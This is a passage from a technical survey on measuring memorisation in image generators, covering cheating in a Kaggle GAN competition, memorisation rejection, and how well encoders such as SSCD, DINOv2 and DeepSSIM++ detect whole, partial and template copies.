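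The choice seems to have worked. In histograms of the labelled submissions, honest and cheating entries form two well-separated peaks under both networks, with a small overlap between them. But the organisers had fitted the threshold to the same submissions they used it to judge, and they don't report how many entries fell on the wrong side. Bai and colleagues defend the late choice by saying that it let the threshold adapt to the submissions and that people dealt with any mistakes. That is a fair defence of the competition's result, but it gives no reason to expect the same threshold to work on other generators.

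Because of the overlap, the penalty hit some honest participants and missed some cheats. Honest participants could appeal, and the organisers read the submitted code to find the cheats. This was slow and needed reviewers who understood generative models. The organisers wanted no deliberate copying in the top 100, since those teams would receive the medals, so they set the threshold for the penalty to catch most of the cheats further down. This cut the review time to about a fifth.

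### How people cheated

The organisers read and labelled the code of the 1,000 best submissions. Because the labels were based on how each program worked, not on how close its images lay to the training set, they are an unusually independent check on a distance test. However, they establish only intent, so they would not reveal copies produced by honest code.

Some participants submitted training photographs unchanged, or altered them by cropping, warping, blending or adding noise. These entries were the easiest to identify, and the penalty generally caught them.

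Others trained a network to store the photographs. They gave each photograph its own input, a list of zeros with a single 1 in a different place, and trained the network to return the matching photograph for each input. Reviewers spotted these programs quickly because they did not look like GANs.

A third approach used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then rebuild it from the code. A participant could train one on the dog photographs, feed the same photographs through it and submit the slightly degraded results. Bai and colleagues explain that the slight compression was meant to avoid the penalty. The lost detail moves each image a little further from its original, and if the average distance passes the threshold, the penalty disappears.

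A variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder designed to generate images, is a legitimate generator when the program feeds random codes into the half of the network that rebuilds images. If the program instead feeds in the codes of training photographs, the same network reproduces the training set. Someone had to read the source code to tell these cases apart, because the programs may differ by only a line or two.

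The most sophisticated entries were memorisation GANs. In an ordinary GAN, the network that judges images trains on both real and generated ones. These participants trained the judging network on the training photographs alone, until it could do little except recognise them. They then froze it and trained the generator against it, with the same page-number inputs in place of random numbers. The result has the structure of a GAN but reproduces the training set. It scored among the best entries, and the organisers banned it after a long argument about whether to allow it.

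The entries with the lowest FIDs on both leaderboards had cheated by storing or reworking the training photographs. Without the penalty and the review, they would have taken the top places.

### Do better generators copy more?

Bai and colleagues also looked at 500 honest submissions, most of them popular GAN designs. Generators with better FIDs tended to produce images closer to the training photographs. The Pearson correlation between FID and memorisation distance, which would be 1 for a perfect straight line, was 0.964 on one leaderboard and 0.955 on the other.

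They read this as unintentional memorisation, and call it a serious and possibly widespread problem. They accept that some correlation is natural, because a good generator should produce images like the training images. But they say the correlation was also high among the 100 best submissions, where people could hardly see any difference in quality. They argue that if these submissions were about equal in quality, a fair quality score should not depend on their distance to the training set.

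The correlation has another possible explanation that involves no copying. A poor GAN produces smeared shapes that lie far from every real photograph. As the GAN improves, its dogs get closer to photographs of dogs in general, including ones outside its training data. The 500 submissions ranged from very good to poor, with FIDs up to about 140, so this effect alone could produce a strong correlation. Each leaderboard also computed FID and the distance from the same network's features, which ties the two numbers more closely together.

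The argument from the top 100 is better, but it relies on people judging image quality by eye. Two sets of 64×64 images can look equally good to a person but differ in quality as measured with Inception, and that difference would affect both FID and the distance. Bai and colleagues also give no figure for the correlation within this group.

The private leaderboard doesn't settle the question either. Its score was partly based on dog photographs that no participant had, and the correlation was still above 0.95. A general improvement in quality could explain this, but the set also contained the ImageNet dogs, and a generator that reproduced its training photographs would score well against other dogs too. Comparing against held-out images could distinguish the two explanations, since only memorisation brings a generator closer to its training images than to similar images it wasn't trained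 on. The organisers released the 1,675 submissions that teams had picked for the final ranking, so someone could still run this comparison.

The later paper, *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection*, supports both explanations in part. Bai and colleagues sorted 5,000 images from BigGAN, a large GAN trained on CIFAR-10, by distance to the training set. Over the full range, closer images looked better, but they saw no difference in quality within the closest fifth, where a smaller distance only meant a closer resemblance to a particular training image.

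They also trained three GANs of increasing complexity. The more complex the model, the better its FID and the closer its images were to the training set relative to held-out images. This is better evidence for unintentional memorisation than the competition's correlation, because getting closer to real images in general would not produce this pattern. But the experiment covered only three related models on one dataset of very small images, and it is not direct evidence about the 500 dog generators.

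### Training a generator to keep its distance

If very close images gain nothing in quality, a GAN can stop improving them. This is the idea behind Memorization Rejection, which Bai and colleagues present in the later paper. Whenever the generator is due for an update, the program follows these steps:

1. It generates an image from random numbers and finds the cosine distance to the nearest training image under Inception.
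2. If the distance is at or below a threshold, it discards the image and tries again.
3. It updates the generator with the first image that passes.

The judging network still trains on all generated images, since Bai and colleagues suspect that it needs them to judge well. They compare the method to early stopping, which ends training before a model overfits, except that their method applies only to some kinds of image. Among CIFAR-10's ten classes, GANs learn cars and ships faster than birds and frogs, which often blend into their backgrounds. The GAN memorised the easily learned classes most. Rejection reduced the memorisation of those classes and barely affected the rest.

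The suggested starting threshold is the average distance between a training image and its nearest neighbour in the training set, which is 0.15 for CIFAR-10. The score C_T measures memorisation. It is zero when generated images lie as close to the training set as held-out images do, and negative when they lie closer. With thresholds up to 0.13, BigGAN memorised less and its FID hardly changed. Higher thresholds reduced memorisation further but made the images worse, and even at 0.16 the score was slightly negative.

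One reason may be that a discarded image contributes nothing to the update, so nothing pushes the generator away from the training image it resembles. Bai and colleagues also stop rejecting images once training ends, so the finished generator can release images that the program would have discarded during training.

A small share of images below 0.13 is evidence about how a generator learned, but if the generator was trained against the distance, the small share may only show that the training worked. Such a generator could in principle meet the threshold the way the autoencoder entries tried to, by altering copies just enough to move them away under Inception while a person would still recognise them.

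Bai and colleagues saw this risk and recomputed C_T with several other networks that had not been used in training. With each one, memorisation fell as the rejection threshold rose. The trend also held across three sets of held-out images. This is good evidence that the generator was not merely exploiting a weakness specific to Inception.

However, Inception and all the networks in this check had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, so they probably ignore many of the same details. A copy that differs from its original mainly in ways they all exaggerate would pass both the training and the check. An encoder trained for another purpose, such as SSCD, or a person looking at the closest pairs would have been a harder test.

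## Which feature space should the distance be measured in?

The Kaggle competition used NASNet and Inception, two networks trained to classify photographs, for scoring. An encoder's training determines which differences between two images change its embedding. Classifying dog breeds doesn't require telling two dalmatians apart, so a network trained to do it may give photographs of two different dalmatians nearly the same embedding. A memorisation test needs an encoder that places those photographs far apart but places each one close to a cropped, recoloured version of itself.

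Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, showed that the goals of copy detection and classification conflict. They trained a series of encoders on ImageNet, varying the strength of a training term that pushes embeddings apart. As they strengthened it, the encoders got better at recognising edited copies and worse at classifying photographs. Classification works best when images of the same class form a dense cluster, but copy detection works best when even those images lie far apart.

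Researchers have used four kinds of encoder for memorisation tests:

| Kind | Example | Training task | Images that tend to end up close together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Inception | Name the object, from 1,000 categories | Objects of one category |
| Language-image | CLIP | Match each image with its caption | Images that the same caption would fit |
| Self-supervised | DINO, DINOv2 | Give different crops of an image the same output, without labels | Images with similar objects and layout |
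| Copy detection | SSCD | Match edited versions of an image and separate everything else | Versions of one image |

### Which parts of an image affect the distance

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, examined eight encoders by using each in place of Inception to calculate FID. They then made heat maps showing how strongly each part of an image affected the resulting distance.

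Inception typically relied on parts of a portrait outside the face, and in bedrooms it usually relied on a single object. These parts corresponded to the ImageNet category Inception would have assigned to the picture. A newer classifier with many more categories had the same problem. CLIP responded mostly to a few main objects, such as the eyes and lips in a portrait or the bed in a bedroom. Stein and colleagues presume that this is because the captions it was trained on seldom describe texture or fine detail. DINOv2 responded to the structure of the whole image as well as to its main objects.

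Training an encoder without labels does not guarantee a good feature space. SimCLR and SwAV, two other self-supervised encoders, often missed important parts of the image. Two more, trained to fill in hidden parts of images, responded to textures and shapes across the whole image but less to what the objects were.

These maps suggest how an Inception distance could miss a copied face. If the score for a portrait depends mostly on the hat and the background, a generator could reproduce the face exactly, change the rest, and produce an image that scores as far from the original. But the maps show what affects the distance between two batches of images, so they are only indirect evidence about the distance between two individual images.

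Stein and colleagues advise replacing Inception with DINOv2 in every measure used to evaluate generated images. Their main evidence is a study of realism in which more than 1,000 paid participants made 207,000 judgements on whether an image was real or generated, covering 41 generators trained on four datasets. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets, yet GANs often had better FIDs. Scores computed with DINOv2 agreed with people's judgements. Scores computed with CLIP and SwAV, which other researchers had proposed as replacements, agreed less well.

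This is a good reason to use DINOv2 for measuring image quality, but a weaker reason to use it for finding copies, because a person can judge whether a portrait looks real without knowing whether it resembles any training image.

It is also uncertain whether training on captions makes CLIP less sensitive to detail. *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions* (2025) describes a method for telling generated images from real ones that at first worked well with DINOv2 and poorly with CLIP. The researchers suspected that the captions were the cause, but CLIP did about as well as DINOv2 once they changed how they compared its embeddings.

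### How SSCD learns to recognise copies

Pizzi and colleagues at Meta built SSCD for content moderation. Once a moderator has ruled on an image, the platform needs to recognise it even after users have cropped it, added text or taken a screenshot. The researchers count two images as copies if and only if both come from the same two-dimensional source. Two tourists' photographs of the Eiffel Tower from the same spot are therefore not copies, however alike they look.

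SSCD builds on SimCLR. Its training repeats these steps:

1. The program takes a batch of 4,096 images and makes two randomly edited versions of each. The edits include crops, flips, colour changes and blur, and some versions also get rotations, overlaid text, emoji or JPEG compression.
2. The network turns each of the 8,192 versions into 512 numbers and scales them to length 1.
3. For each version, the program compares the cosine similarity to its partner, the other version of the same image, with the similarities to everything else in the batch.
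4. It adds a penalty when versions of different images lie close together.
5. It adjusts the network to reduce both quantities and moves on to the next batch.

Step 3 uses this formula, in which s is a cosine similarity and the sum covers every other version in the batch, including the partner:

loss = −log [ exp(s_partner / 0.05) / sum of exp(s_k / 0.05) ]

Suppose a version has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner, and only one other image is close to it, with a similarity of 0.6. The fraction is then e^16 / (e^16 + e^12), or about 0.98, and the loss is close to zero. If the other image also had a similarity of 0.8, the fraction would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. The network can reduce this loss by pulling partners together or by pushing other images away.

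The penalty in step 4 is the negative average of the logarithm of each version's distance to the nearest version of a different image. Because of the logarithm, moving two images from 0.1 to 0.2 apart reduces the penalty as much as moving them from 0.5 to 1.0. The penalty therefore acts mainly on images that are very close together, and it spreads the embeddings over the whole space. Pizzi and colleagues gave it a weight of 30. Above 40, training became unstable, and the network tended to spread the embeddings evenly without keeping copies near each other.

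SSCD was also meant to recognise partial copies. In a small share of training cases, the program blended two images, or pasted a rectangle from one into the other, and treated the result as a match for both.

They measured the effect of each change using DISC2021, a benchmark with a million reference images and 50,000 queries, of which 10,000 are edited copies of a reference. The score below would be 100 if every true match had a higher similarity than every false one. A high score requires a single threshold to work for all queries, as a memorisation test does.

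| Version, trained on ImageNet | Score |
|---|---|
| SimCLR | 9.4 |
| + different pooling and stronger blur | 14.1 |
| + 0.05 instead of 0.1 in the loss formula | 26.0 |
| + 512 numbers and a simpler final layer | 33.0 |
| + penalty for crowding | 50.4 |
| + rotations, text, emoji and compression | 55.5 |
| + blended and pasted images | 56.8 |

The crowding penalty raised the score more than any other change. DINO scored 32.2 on the same benchmark, and SSCD scored 61.5 when Pizzi and colleagues trained it on images from the benchmark's training set, which contains none of the copies.

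These results are strong evidence that SSCD recognises edited photographs, but weaker evidence that it recognises copies made by generators, which distort images in other ways. A diffusion model might redraw a hand or smooth a wall, and SSCD's training includes no such edits.

Pizzi and colleagues also meant SSCD to produce only a shortlist, with a slower method then comparing each candidate with the query in detail. Memorisation studies often skip this second stage and treat any pair that scores above a threshold as a copy. *MONET* reports that Pizzi and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.75, at which 90% of flagged pairs on DISC2021 are real copies. But one in five DISC2021 queries is a copy. If a generator copies one time in a thousand, far fewer than 90% of the pairs above 0.75 may be copies.

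### The comparison that established SSCD

SSCD became the usual encoder for this test after Somepalli and colleagues compared ten encoders. No labelled collection of generated copies existed, so they tested the encoders on ten substitute datasets. Five were existing image-search datasets, such as photographs of Paris landmarks. They made the other five by reusing part of one image in another, so they knew which images shared content.

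For each query image, an encoder ranked the other images by similarity. The encoder's score is its mean average precision, which approaches 100 when the correct matches come first. The table shows five of the ten tests for four encoders. Swin is a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

| What counts as a match | SSCD | DINO | CLIP | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another photograph of the same Paris landmark | 45.8 | 45.4 | 68.9 | 72.1 |
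| Another bird of the same kind | 2.0 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 15.5 |
| An object or background cut from one photograph, altered and pasted into another | 67.0 | 46.4 | 20.4 | 24.5 |
| A photograph with half of it redrawn by a diffusion model | 99.9 | 98.9 | 47.5 | 40.7 |
| A photograph with everything but one square patch redrawn | 96.1 | 95.9 | 8.8 | 14.8 |

DINO and Swin had an average rank of 4.1 across all ten tests and SSCD had 4.2, but this average mixes two tasks. An encoder scores well on the bird test by matching different birds of the same kind, which would be a false alarm in a memorisation test, so SSCD's low score of 2.0 there is arguably a point in its favour. On the five collections with reused content, SSCD came first in four and DINO in one, while CLIP and Swin were far behind on most. These collections may favour SSCD a little because it had trained on ImageNet photographs with pasted-in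 rectangles, but DINO did nearly as well without that training.

Somepalli and colleagues got DINO's results with an unusual way of comparing embeddings, the split-product. They cut each embedding into chunks, one for each small patch of the image, compared the corresponding chunks, and kept the highest similarity. They give the example of a generated picture with a car copied from one photograph and a tree from another. With a single vector per image, the picture can be very similar to both photographs only if they are also similar to each other. If it scores 0.9 against each, the photographs must score at least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62 against each other, even if they have nothing in common. The split-product avoids this because the car and the tree can match in different chunks.

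"Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?" used SSCD to search 12 million training images because it was much faster than DINO with the split-product, which had been slightly better at finding copies in the paper's earlier experiments. Many later studies followed this choice, which was made partly to save computing time.

The 12 million images came from a collection, filtered for image quality, that the makers of Stable Diffusion had used in the final rounds of training. One generated image closely resembled Munch's *The Scream*. The painting was among the 600 million images used for fine-tuning but not among the 12 million, so the search could not find it.

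The threshold of 0.5 also came from looking at examples. Somepalli and colleagues did not report how many of the 170 or so images above it were copies, or how many copies scored lower. The 1.88% is therefore the share of outputs that scored above 0.5, and the share that were copies could be higher or lower.

Their experiment with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet shows why the scores need inspection. They generated 1,000 images for each of 100 classes. No score passed 0.65, and the highest-scoring pairs in each class included very similar images but no exact copies. The highest scores came from theatre curtains, peacocks and bananas, classes in which the real photographs also resemble each other.

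The captions were another weakness, because they came from the training data and could make copying more likely. The same group's follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), used 100,000 prompts written by real users and searched about 400 million training images, roughly 40% of the training set for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The group still expected SSCD to have missed some matches, and also found false matches where the generated image had a simple texture.

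### Later work with SSCD and its rivals

*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) tests a memorisation detector on labels taken from SSCD scores. It counts generated images scoring above 0.9 as memorised and those below 0.5 as new, and leaves out the rest. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the hard cases, so a detector that does well on these labels might do much worse on a generator's full output.

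This paper and *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* both apply SSCD to the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10. Pizzi and colleagues trained SSCD on images 224 pixels wide, so their benchmark results may not carry over to images as small as CIFAR-10's.

SSCD is less consistent when only part of an image matches. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) compares SSCD with its own patch-based measure on pairs made by replacing 25% or 50% of the patches in one image with patches from another. SSCD scores varied more for these pairs, while the patch-based measure averaged 0.27 and 0.51, close to the true proportions.

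Newer copy detectors score higher on the benchmark. Lu (2025), in *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection*, describes a training method that tracks where each pixel goes during editing. It scored 72.6 when the encoder produced one vector per image, and 88.7 when a network examined the two images together. Lu may have used a different part of the benchmark from Pizzi and colleagues, so the 72.6 is not directly comparable with SSCD's 61.5. Lu's own two results are a better comparison, and they suggest that compressing an image into one vector loses much of the evidence of copying. Comparing images in pairs is slow, though, so it suits the second stage better than the search.

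Chen, Vice and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, combine the outputs of an image-patch encoder, CLIP and a texture network into one vector, and call a pair a copy if its cosine similarity exceeds 0.938. They report that this measure outperforms SSCD and others, but the evidence is weak because they chose the threshold using the same 1,200 pairs they tested on, and only about 25 of those were near-exact copies.

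Their robustness test follows one generated image and its match through ten alterations, such as noise, flips and rotation. The similarity they measure stays between 0.748 and 0.970, which they describe as stable, but seven of the ten values are below 0.938, their threshold for a copy. SSCD's score for the pair fell from 0.68 to below 0.5 under eight of the ten alterations, so at those thresholds the two methods lose the match about equally often.

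### Brain scans, where a general encoder fails

Brain scans are a hard case for any encoder trained on ordinary photographs. The scans in a study usually show the same slice of the same organ in the same position, and patients differ in fine details, such as the folds of the cortex, that can identify a person. SSCD's training probably makes it less sensitive to these details, because half of the training images were heavily blurred. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that the blurring helps SSCD disregard fine-grained noise in copied photographs, but it could also hide the differences between two patients.

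To build their test, Scardace and colleagues trained a diffusion model in a way meant to encourage copying. They used 2,195 brain slices, duplicated each slice up to 15 times, and gave each one a unique caption that included a patient number. They then generated 65,850 images. For each real slice, they chose the two generated images that scored highest on a similarity measure that none of the competing methods uses, and two more at random. Three experts labelled the resulting 8,780 pairs.

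An exact duplicate had to match the real scan in every anatomical structure. A near-duplicate was still recognisable as the same brain but had local changes, such as a distorted boundary. The experts' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.99 out of 1.

Scardace and colleagues then compared the methods on perfectly aligned pairs, and again after random flips, slight rotations and changes of contrast. The scores are macro F1, the average F1 over the three categories.

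| Method | Aligned pairs | Altered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 94% | 30% |
| Pixel distance | 82% | 31% |
| SSCD | 66% | 42% |
| BioMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP | 29% | 36% |
| DeepSSIM | 68% | 67% |
| DeepSSIM++ | 85% | 81% |

SSCD did worse than plain pixel distance on the aligned pairs, even with thresholds fitted to similar scans. On the altered pairs it recognised only 3% of the exact duplicates, although it was trained with flips and rotations. Better thresholds would not fix this, because even a threshold that accepted 5% of the other pairs as exact duplicates would catch only 54% of the real ones when aligned and 28% when altered. With SSIM, the share caught would fall from 100% when aligned to 12% when altered, because a small rotation puts different tissue in each patch it compares.

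Training an encoder on medical images is not enough by itself. BioMedCLIP learned from medical images and their captions, but the same caption can fit many patients' scans. Another method trained its encoder on the same brain slices as the generator and scored 29% on both sets. Its average is lower because it sorts pairs into only two categories, but it also detected just 23% of the aligned exact duplicates at the 5% false-alarm rate.

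DeepSSIM++ instead learns to estimate the SSIM two scans would have if they were aligned first. During training, the program aligns a real scan with a generated one, evens out their brightness and computes their SSIM. It then alters each scan separately with random flips, rotations, shifts, zooms, noise or changes of contrast, and the network turns each altered scan into an embedding of 256 numbers. The loss is the squared difference between the cosine similarity of the two embeddings and the SSIM of the aligned pair.

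The network was pretrained on ImageNet. DeepSSIM, the first version, takes its embedding only from the network's deepest layers. DeepSSIM++ combines features from four depths, which reduced the average error in the predicted SSIM by about a fifth.

DeepSSIM++ classifies a pair as a near-duplicate above 0.76 and as an exact duplicate at 0.92 or higher. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (Scardace, Puglisi and colleagues, 2025) used thresholds of 0.6 and 0.85 for the first version, DeepSSIM. With those thresholds, DeepSSIM scored 41% on the new aligned pairs, compared with 68% after refitting, even though the scans came from the same source. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the DeepSSIM++ thresholds reduced its score from 85% to 71%.

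The labels may also favour methods based on SSIM. On the 13,170 pairs in the first study, plain SSIM had 99.98% agreement with the expert labels. Agreement that close is surprising for borderline scans and suggests that the experts were judging something very close to what SSIM measures. The newer study used revised labelling rules, and SSIM's score of 94% there is more believable.

DeepSSIM++ catches only 69% of aligned exact duplicates and 58% of altered ones. A missed duplicate matters less if it is classified as a near-duplicate, because a reviewer would probably still look at it. A hospital could also use DeepSSIM++ to find the few training scans closest to each generated one, align them, and make the final decision with SSIM, which was the most accurate method on aligned pairs. Checking a few candidates per image would take little time.

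It is unclear how well DeepSSIM++ would work on another generator. Scardace and colleagues kept the training and test pairs separate, but both came from the same 2,195 real scans and the same generator's output. The encoder had probably trained on many of the test patients and on the kinds of errors this generator makes. When the researchers applied the first version, DeepSSIM, to chest X-rays, they trained a new generator and retrained DeepSSIM on its images. It scored 77% on aligned pairs and 76% on altered ones, so the method can work on another part of the body after retraining. Neither study tests a trained encoder on images from a generator it was not trained on.

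## When does the test miss copying?

SSCD's failure on brain scans is an extreme case, because the scans differ so little from one another. The test also misses copies among ordinary pictures, and a better encoder prevents only some of these misses. The copied part may be too small to raise the score of the whole picture. The test can also miss a copy because the generator did not produce it during sampling, or because the original was not among the images searched.

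### A copied object in a new scene

An encoder such as SSCD produces one vector for a whole picture, so the vector depends on a copied object's surroundings as well as on the object. A simplified encoder shows how much this matters. Suppose it gives each quarter of a picture a vector of length 1, adds the four vectors and scales the sum to length 1. Suppose also that quarters with unrelated content have vectors at right angles, so that their dot product is 0. If a generated image shares one quarter with a training image, the dot product of the two sums is 1, and each sum has a length of √4, or 2:

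similarity = 1 / (2 × 2) = 0.25

With this encoder, the similarity equals the share of the picture that matches, so two images that match in two of their four quarters have a similarity of 0.5. A perfect copy of an object that fills a quarter of the frame would score 0.25, far below every threshold in use for SSCD.

SSCD's own scores follow roughly the same pattern in the pasted pairs that *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* made from 100 well-known images. The scores are averages over ten pairs for each image.

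| Share of the picture copied | Average SSCD score | Range across the 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.95 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Half | 0.63 | 0.41–0.71 |
| A quarter | 0.22 | 0.16–0.48 |
| None | 0.04 | 0.00–0.11 |

With a quarter copied, none of the 100 images reached an average of 0.5, the lowest of the usual thresholds. With half copied, none reached 0.75. The researchers pasted the content in pixel for pixel, so an object that a generator has redrawn would probably score even lower.

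The same thing happens with real generators. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows images from Stable Diffusion that all repeat the same part of a training image. Some score above 0.5 and others below, although they differ only in the part the generator did not copy. Whether the test flags such an image therefore depends on the part that poses no risk.

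Even a small change to an image can lower its similarity score a lot. When Chen, Vice and colleagues covered 10% of a generated image, its SSCD score fell to 0.391, the largest drop from any of the ten alterations they tried. They tested only one pair of images, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

A better encoder of the same kind would help only a little, because a single vector would still have to describe the whole picture. Comparing regions works better. The cultural-icon researchers divided each picture into a grid of 16 patches and embedded each patch with DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. They then compared every generated patch with every reference patch, regardless of position, and counted a generated patch as reused if its best match scored above 0.6. This is the patch-based measure that stayed close to the true share of copied content.

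Splitting each picture into sixteen patches means storing 16 times as many vectors and making 256 times as many comparisons. At the speed assumed earlier, checking 10,000 generated images against two billion training images would take about six days instead of half an hour, and embeddings of the same length would fill 64 terabytes instead of 4. Small patches also match by accident more often, since one piece of blue sky looks much like another.

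Chen, Liu and colleagues find the copied region using the generator itself. As Stable Diffusion removes noise, it computes how strongly each patch of the image depends on each word of the prompt and on a marker that ends the prompt. At the last step, this marker normally has almost no influence on any patch, but its influence is unusually strong in copied regions. The researchers generated 16 images from each of 300 prompts that cause copying and 300 that do not. The marker's influence stayed near zero for the ordinary prompts and was much higher for the others, especially when the generator had copied the whole picture.

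The strong values mark the copied region, so a comparison can ignore the rest of the image. Finding the region this way takes one run of the generator and no training data. However, it requires access to the generator's internal calculations, which companies that sell access to a closed model do not provide. It also does not identify the original image, so someone who wants to know what the generator copied still has to search for it.

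### Scoring the object and the background separately

Di and colleagues designed a measure called FB-Mem (2025) to tell copied objects apart from copied backgrounds. It compares a generated image with a training image in three steps:

1. A segmentation network, which outlines objects, separates the foreground of each image from its background.
2. The program computes three similarity scores, for the whole images, the foregrounds and the backgrounds. It uses MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares the images at several sizes.
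3. If the whole-image score reaches the threshold, the pair counts as a verbatim copy. Otherwise the program checks the foreground and then the background, and labels the pair a foreground copy, a background copy or no copy.

If the foreground covers 3% or less of the generated image, the program compares the whole generated image with the training image's foreground, in case the segmentation failed.

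The researchers used FB-Mem to test how well published methods remove memorisation from a trained generator, for example by switching off the neurons that seem responsible. They generated five images from each of 500 prompts known to cause copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared all 2,500 with 498 training images, then repeated this after applying each method. Most methods removed more than 90% of the verbatim copies, and background copies also fell sharply, but many foreground copies remained. Counting only whole-image matches would therefore make it seem that these methods had almost solved the problem.

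The number of remaining foreground copies is uncertain, however. FB-Mem sets everything outside the foreground to zero in both pictures, so these areas match perfectly. If the objects are small, most of each picture is blank, which could raise the score even when the objects differ. But MS-SSIM compares the same positions in both pictures, so it would probably miss an object copied to the other side of the frame.

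Di and colleagues also tested SSCD on template copies. They labelled 1,500 generated images by hand as verbatim copies, template copies or neither. A randomly chosen template copy had a higher SSCD score than a randomly chosen non-copy 99.2% of the time. Yet with the usual threshold of 0.5, SSCD's F1 score on the same task was only 0.343. The reported F1 scores and accuracies suggest that this threshold caught fewer than a third of the template copies. A threshold that flagged 1% of the non-copies would have caught 99.3% of the template copies.

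This suggests that much of the failure came from the threshold, which can be lowered without extra computation. But the result is probably too optimistic for two reasons. The labellers compared each image with up to ten candidates picked by FB-Mem and SSCD, so they may have marked a copy as new if both methods missed its original. The search also covered only 498 training images. Among millions, a generated image that isn't a copy is much more likely to have a moderately similar neighbour, and a threshold low enough to catch templates would flag many such images.

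FB-Mem would be a slow way to search training images. Comparing one generated image with 500 training images took 24 seconds with MS-SSIM. At that rate, searching 12 million images would take nearly a week for each generated image. SSCD took more than five minutes for the same 500, but that time probably includes encoding the images, which researchers need to do only once.

FB-Mem therefore suits the second stage, when another method has already produced a shortlist. But if that method is a whole-image encoder, the shortlist may leave out the original of a partial copy. An original that shares a quarter of its content with the generated picture scores about 0.22 under SSCD, and many unrelated images in a training set of millions could score higher.

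### How much of a cultural icon a picture reuses

Some prompts evoke a particular image without describing it. For example, "The Dark Side of the Moon" typically produces the prism and rainbow of the Pink Floyd album cover. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* tests 767 such titles of artworks, albums, photographs, films and television series on five image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and Google's Imagen 4, with ten images per title from each. It measures reuse with the 16-patch method, and only for images in which the reference was recognisable.

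They compared the results with PDFE, a network that predicts how much two images resemble each other on a scale from 0 to 5. Among titles with a single reference image, such as paintings and album covers, 24 combinations of generator and title reached the top level. Their share of reused patches averaged 49% but ranged from 4% to 93%. A high score for the whole picture could therefore mean a near-complete copy or a new picture with the same composition.

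Low PDFE levels matter more for identifying missed copies. At level 1, where PDFE predicted little resemblance, reuse averaged only 10% but reached 88% in one case. Even at level 0, it reached 84% in one case. Averaging may explain part of this. If one of ten images copied the painting and the other nine ignored it, the reuse figure would cover only the copy, while an average PDFE score would cover all ten.

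PDFE is a different measure from SSCD, so these figures do not give SSCD's miss rate. The researchers also measured reuse against one well-known picture of each artwork or album, not against the training data.

To check a region-level measure of reuse, 300 people rated 1,000 pairs of images, with three people rating each pair. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with the measured reuse overall, but only 0.35 for pairs with moderate reuse. Region-level matching can therefore separate heavy reuse from almost none, but it is much less reliable in between. Human review does not fully settle the cases in between either, because people also find partial transformations hard to judge.

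### Templates that people recognise

Many template copies reproduce photographs from online shops, like Webster's example of a furnished room in which the carpet changes. When a generator repeats a shop's photograph of a person in a T-shirt but fills in a new print, the print may dominate an embedding of the whole picture, even though the rest of the picture is copied.

Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2026), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, looked for such copies without using captions from the training data. They collected 108 product phrases, such as "Area Rug", mostly from shopping websites, added simple descriptions such as "Galaxy" or "Floral", and used these prompts to generate 11,400 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They identified 67 templates from 43 of the phrases. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person.

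To find the templates, they used a segmentation network to mask out the part a shop would change, and compared the rest using CLIP. They treated two generated images as a possible template if their cosine similarity was above 0.95. The segmentation was not accurate enough to find all the templates, so they also looked through the images by eye and traced many originals with Google's image search and on shopping websites.

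The researchers had relied on their own judgement to identify copying, so they ran a user study with 56 original images and the generated images they believed had copied from them. Seventy volunteers each answered 18 or 19 questions. Each question showed an original beside two images generated from the same prompt with different random starting points, and the volunteer had to say whether the first, the second, both or neither contained elements copied from the original. In some questions both did, and in others neither did.

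The volunteers' answers supported the researchers' labels. But an automated check that earlier studies had used, which looks for matching edges, often missed copying that people clearly saw.

Using the same prompt for both images is a good control, because any picture of a T-shirt will resemble the original to some extent. But the researchers chose the examples, recruited the volunteers from their personal networks, and told them in the question to look for copied elements. The study is good evidence that people can see these copies when the original is beside them, but it does not show how often the nearest-neighbour test would miss copies in a generator's ordinary output.

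Human review is effective but slow. Seventy people gave about 1,300 answers to check 56 originals that had already been found for them. Masking the part of an image that varies is faster, but its success depends on the segmentation. Yarkoni and colleagues also tried the detector that Chen, Liu and colleagues had built around the end-of-prompt marker. It caught 72% of the images with template copies, but only 52% of the images it flagged were copies. A generator's operators could use it to choose images for review, but not to decide which are copies.

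### Small images

The two most common automatic measures can also disagree about which generated images are closest to the training data. In *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024) needed a reliable set of copies to test a theory of memorisation. They generated 50,000 images with each of two models trained on CIFAR-10, the diffusion model iDDPM and the GAN StyleGAN2-ADA. They found each image's nearest training image with SSCD and again with a calibrated pixel distance, which accounts for how close other training images are.

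The two measures gave very different results, and both produced many misses. The researchers therefore looked at the closest pairs under each measure and labelled them by hand as exact copies, looser copies of an object or layout, or not copies:

| Model | Images generated | Closest pairs taken from each measure | Images labelled by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| iDDPM | 50,000 | 300 | just under 600 |
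| StyleGAN2-ADA | 50,000 | 250 | just under 500 |

The last column shows how little pixel distance and SSCD agreed. Each measure picked 300 images from iDDPM, and nearly 600 different images had to be labelled, so hardly any were on both lists. Both lists included exact copies for each model, so a researcher who used only one measure would have missed most of the copies on the other list. For StyleGAN2-ADA, only SSCD found looser copies.

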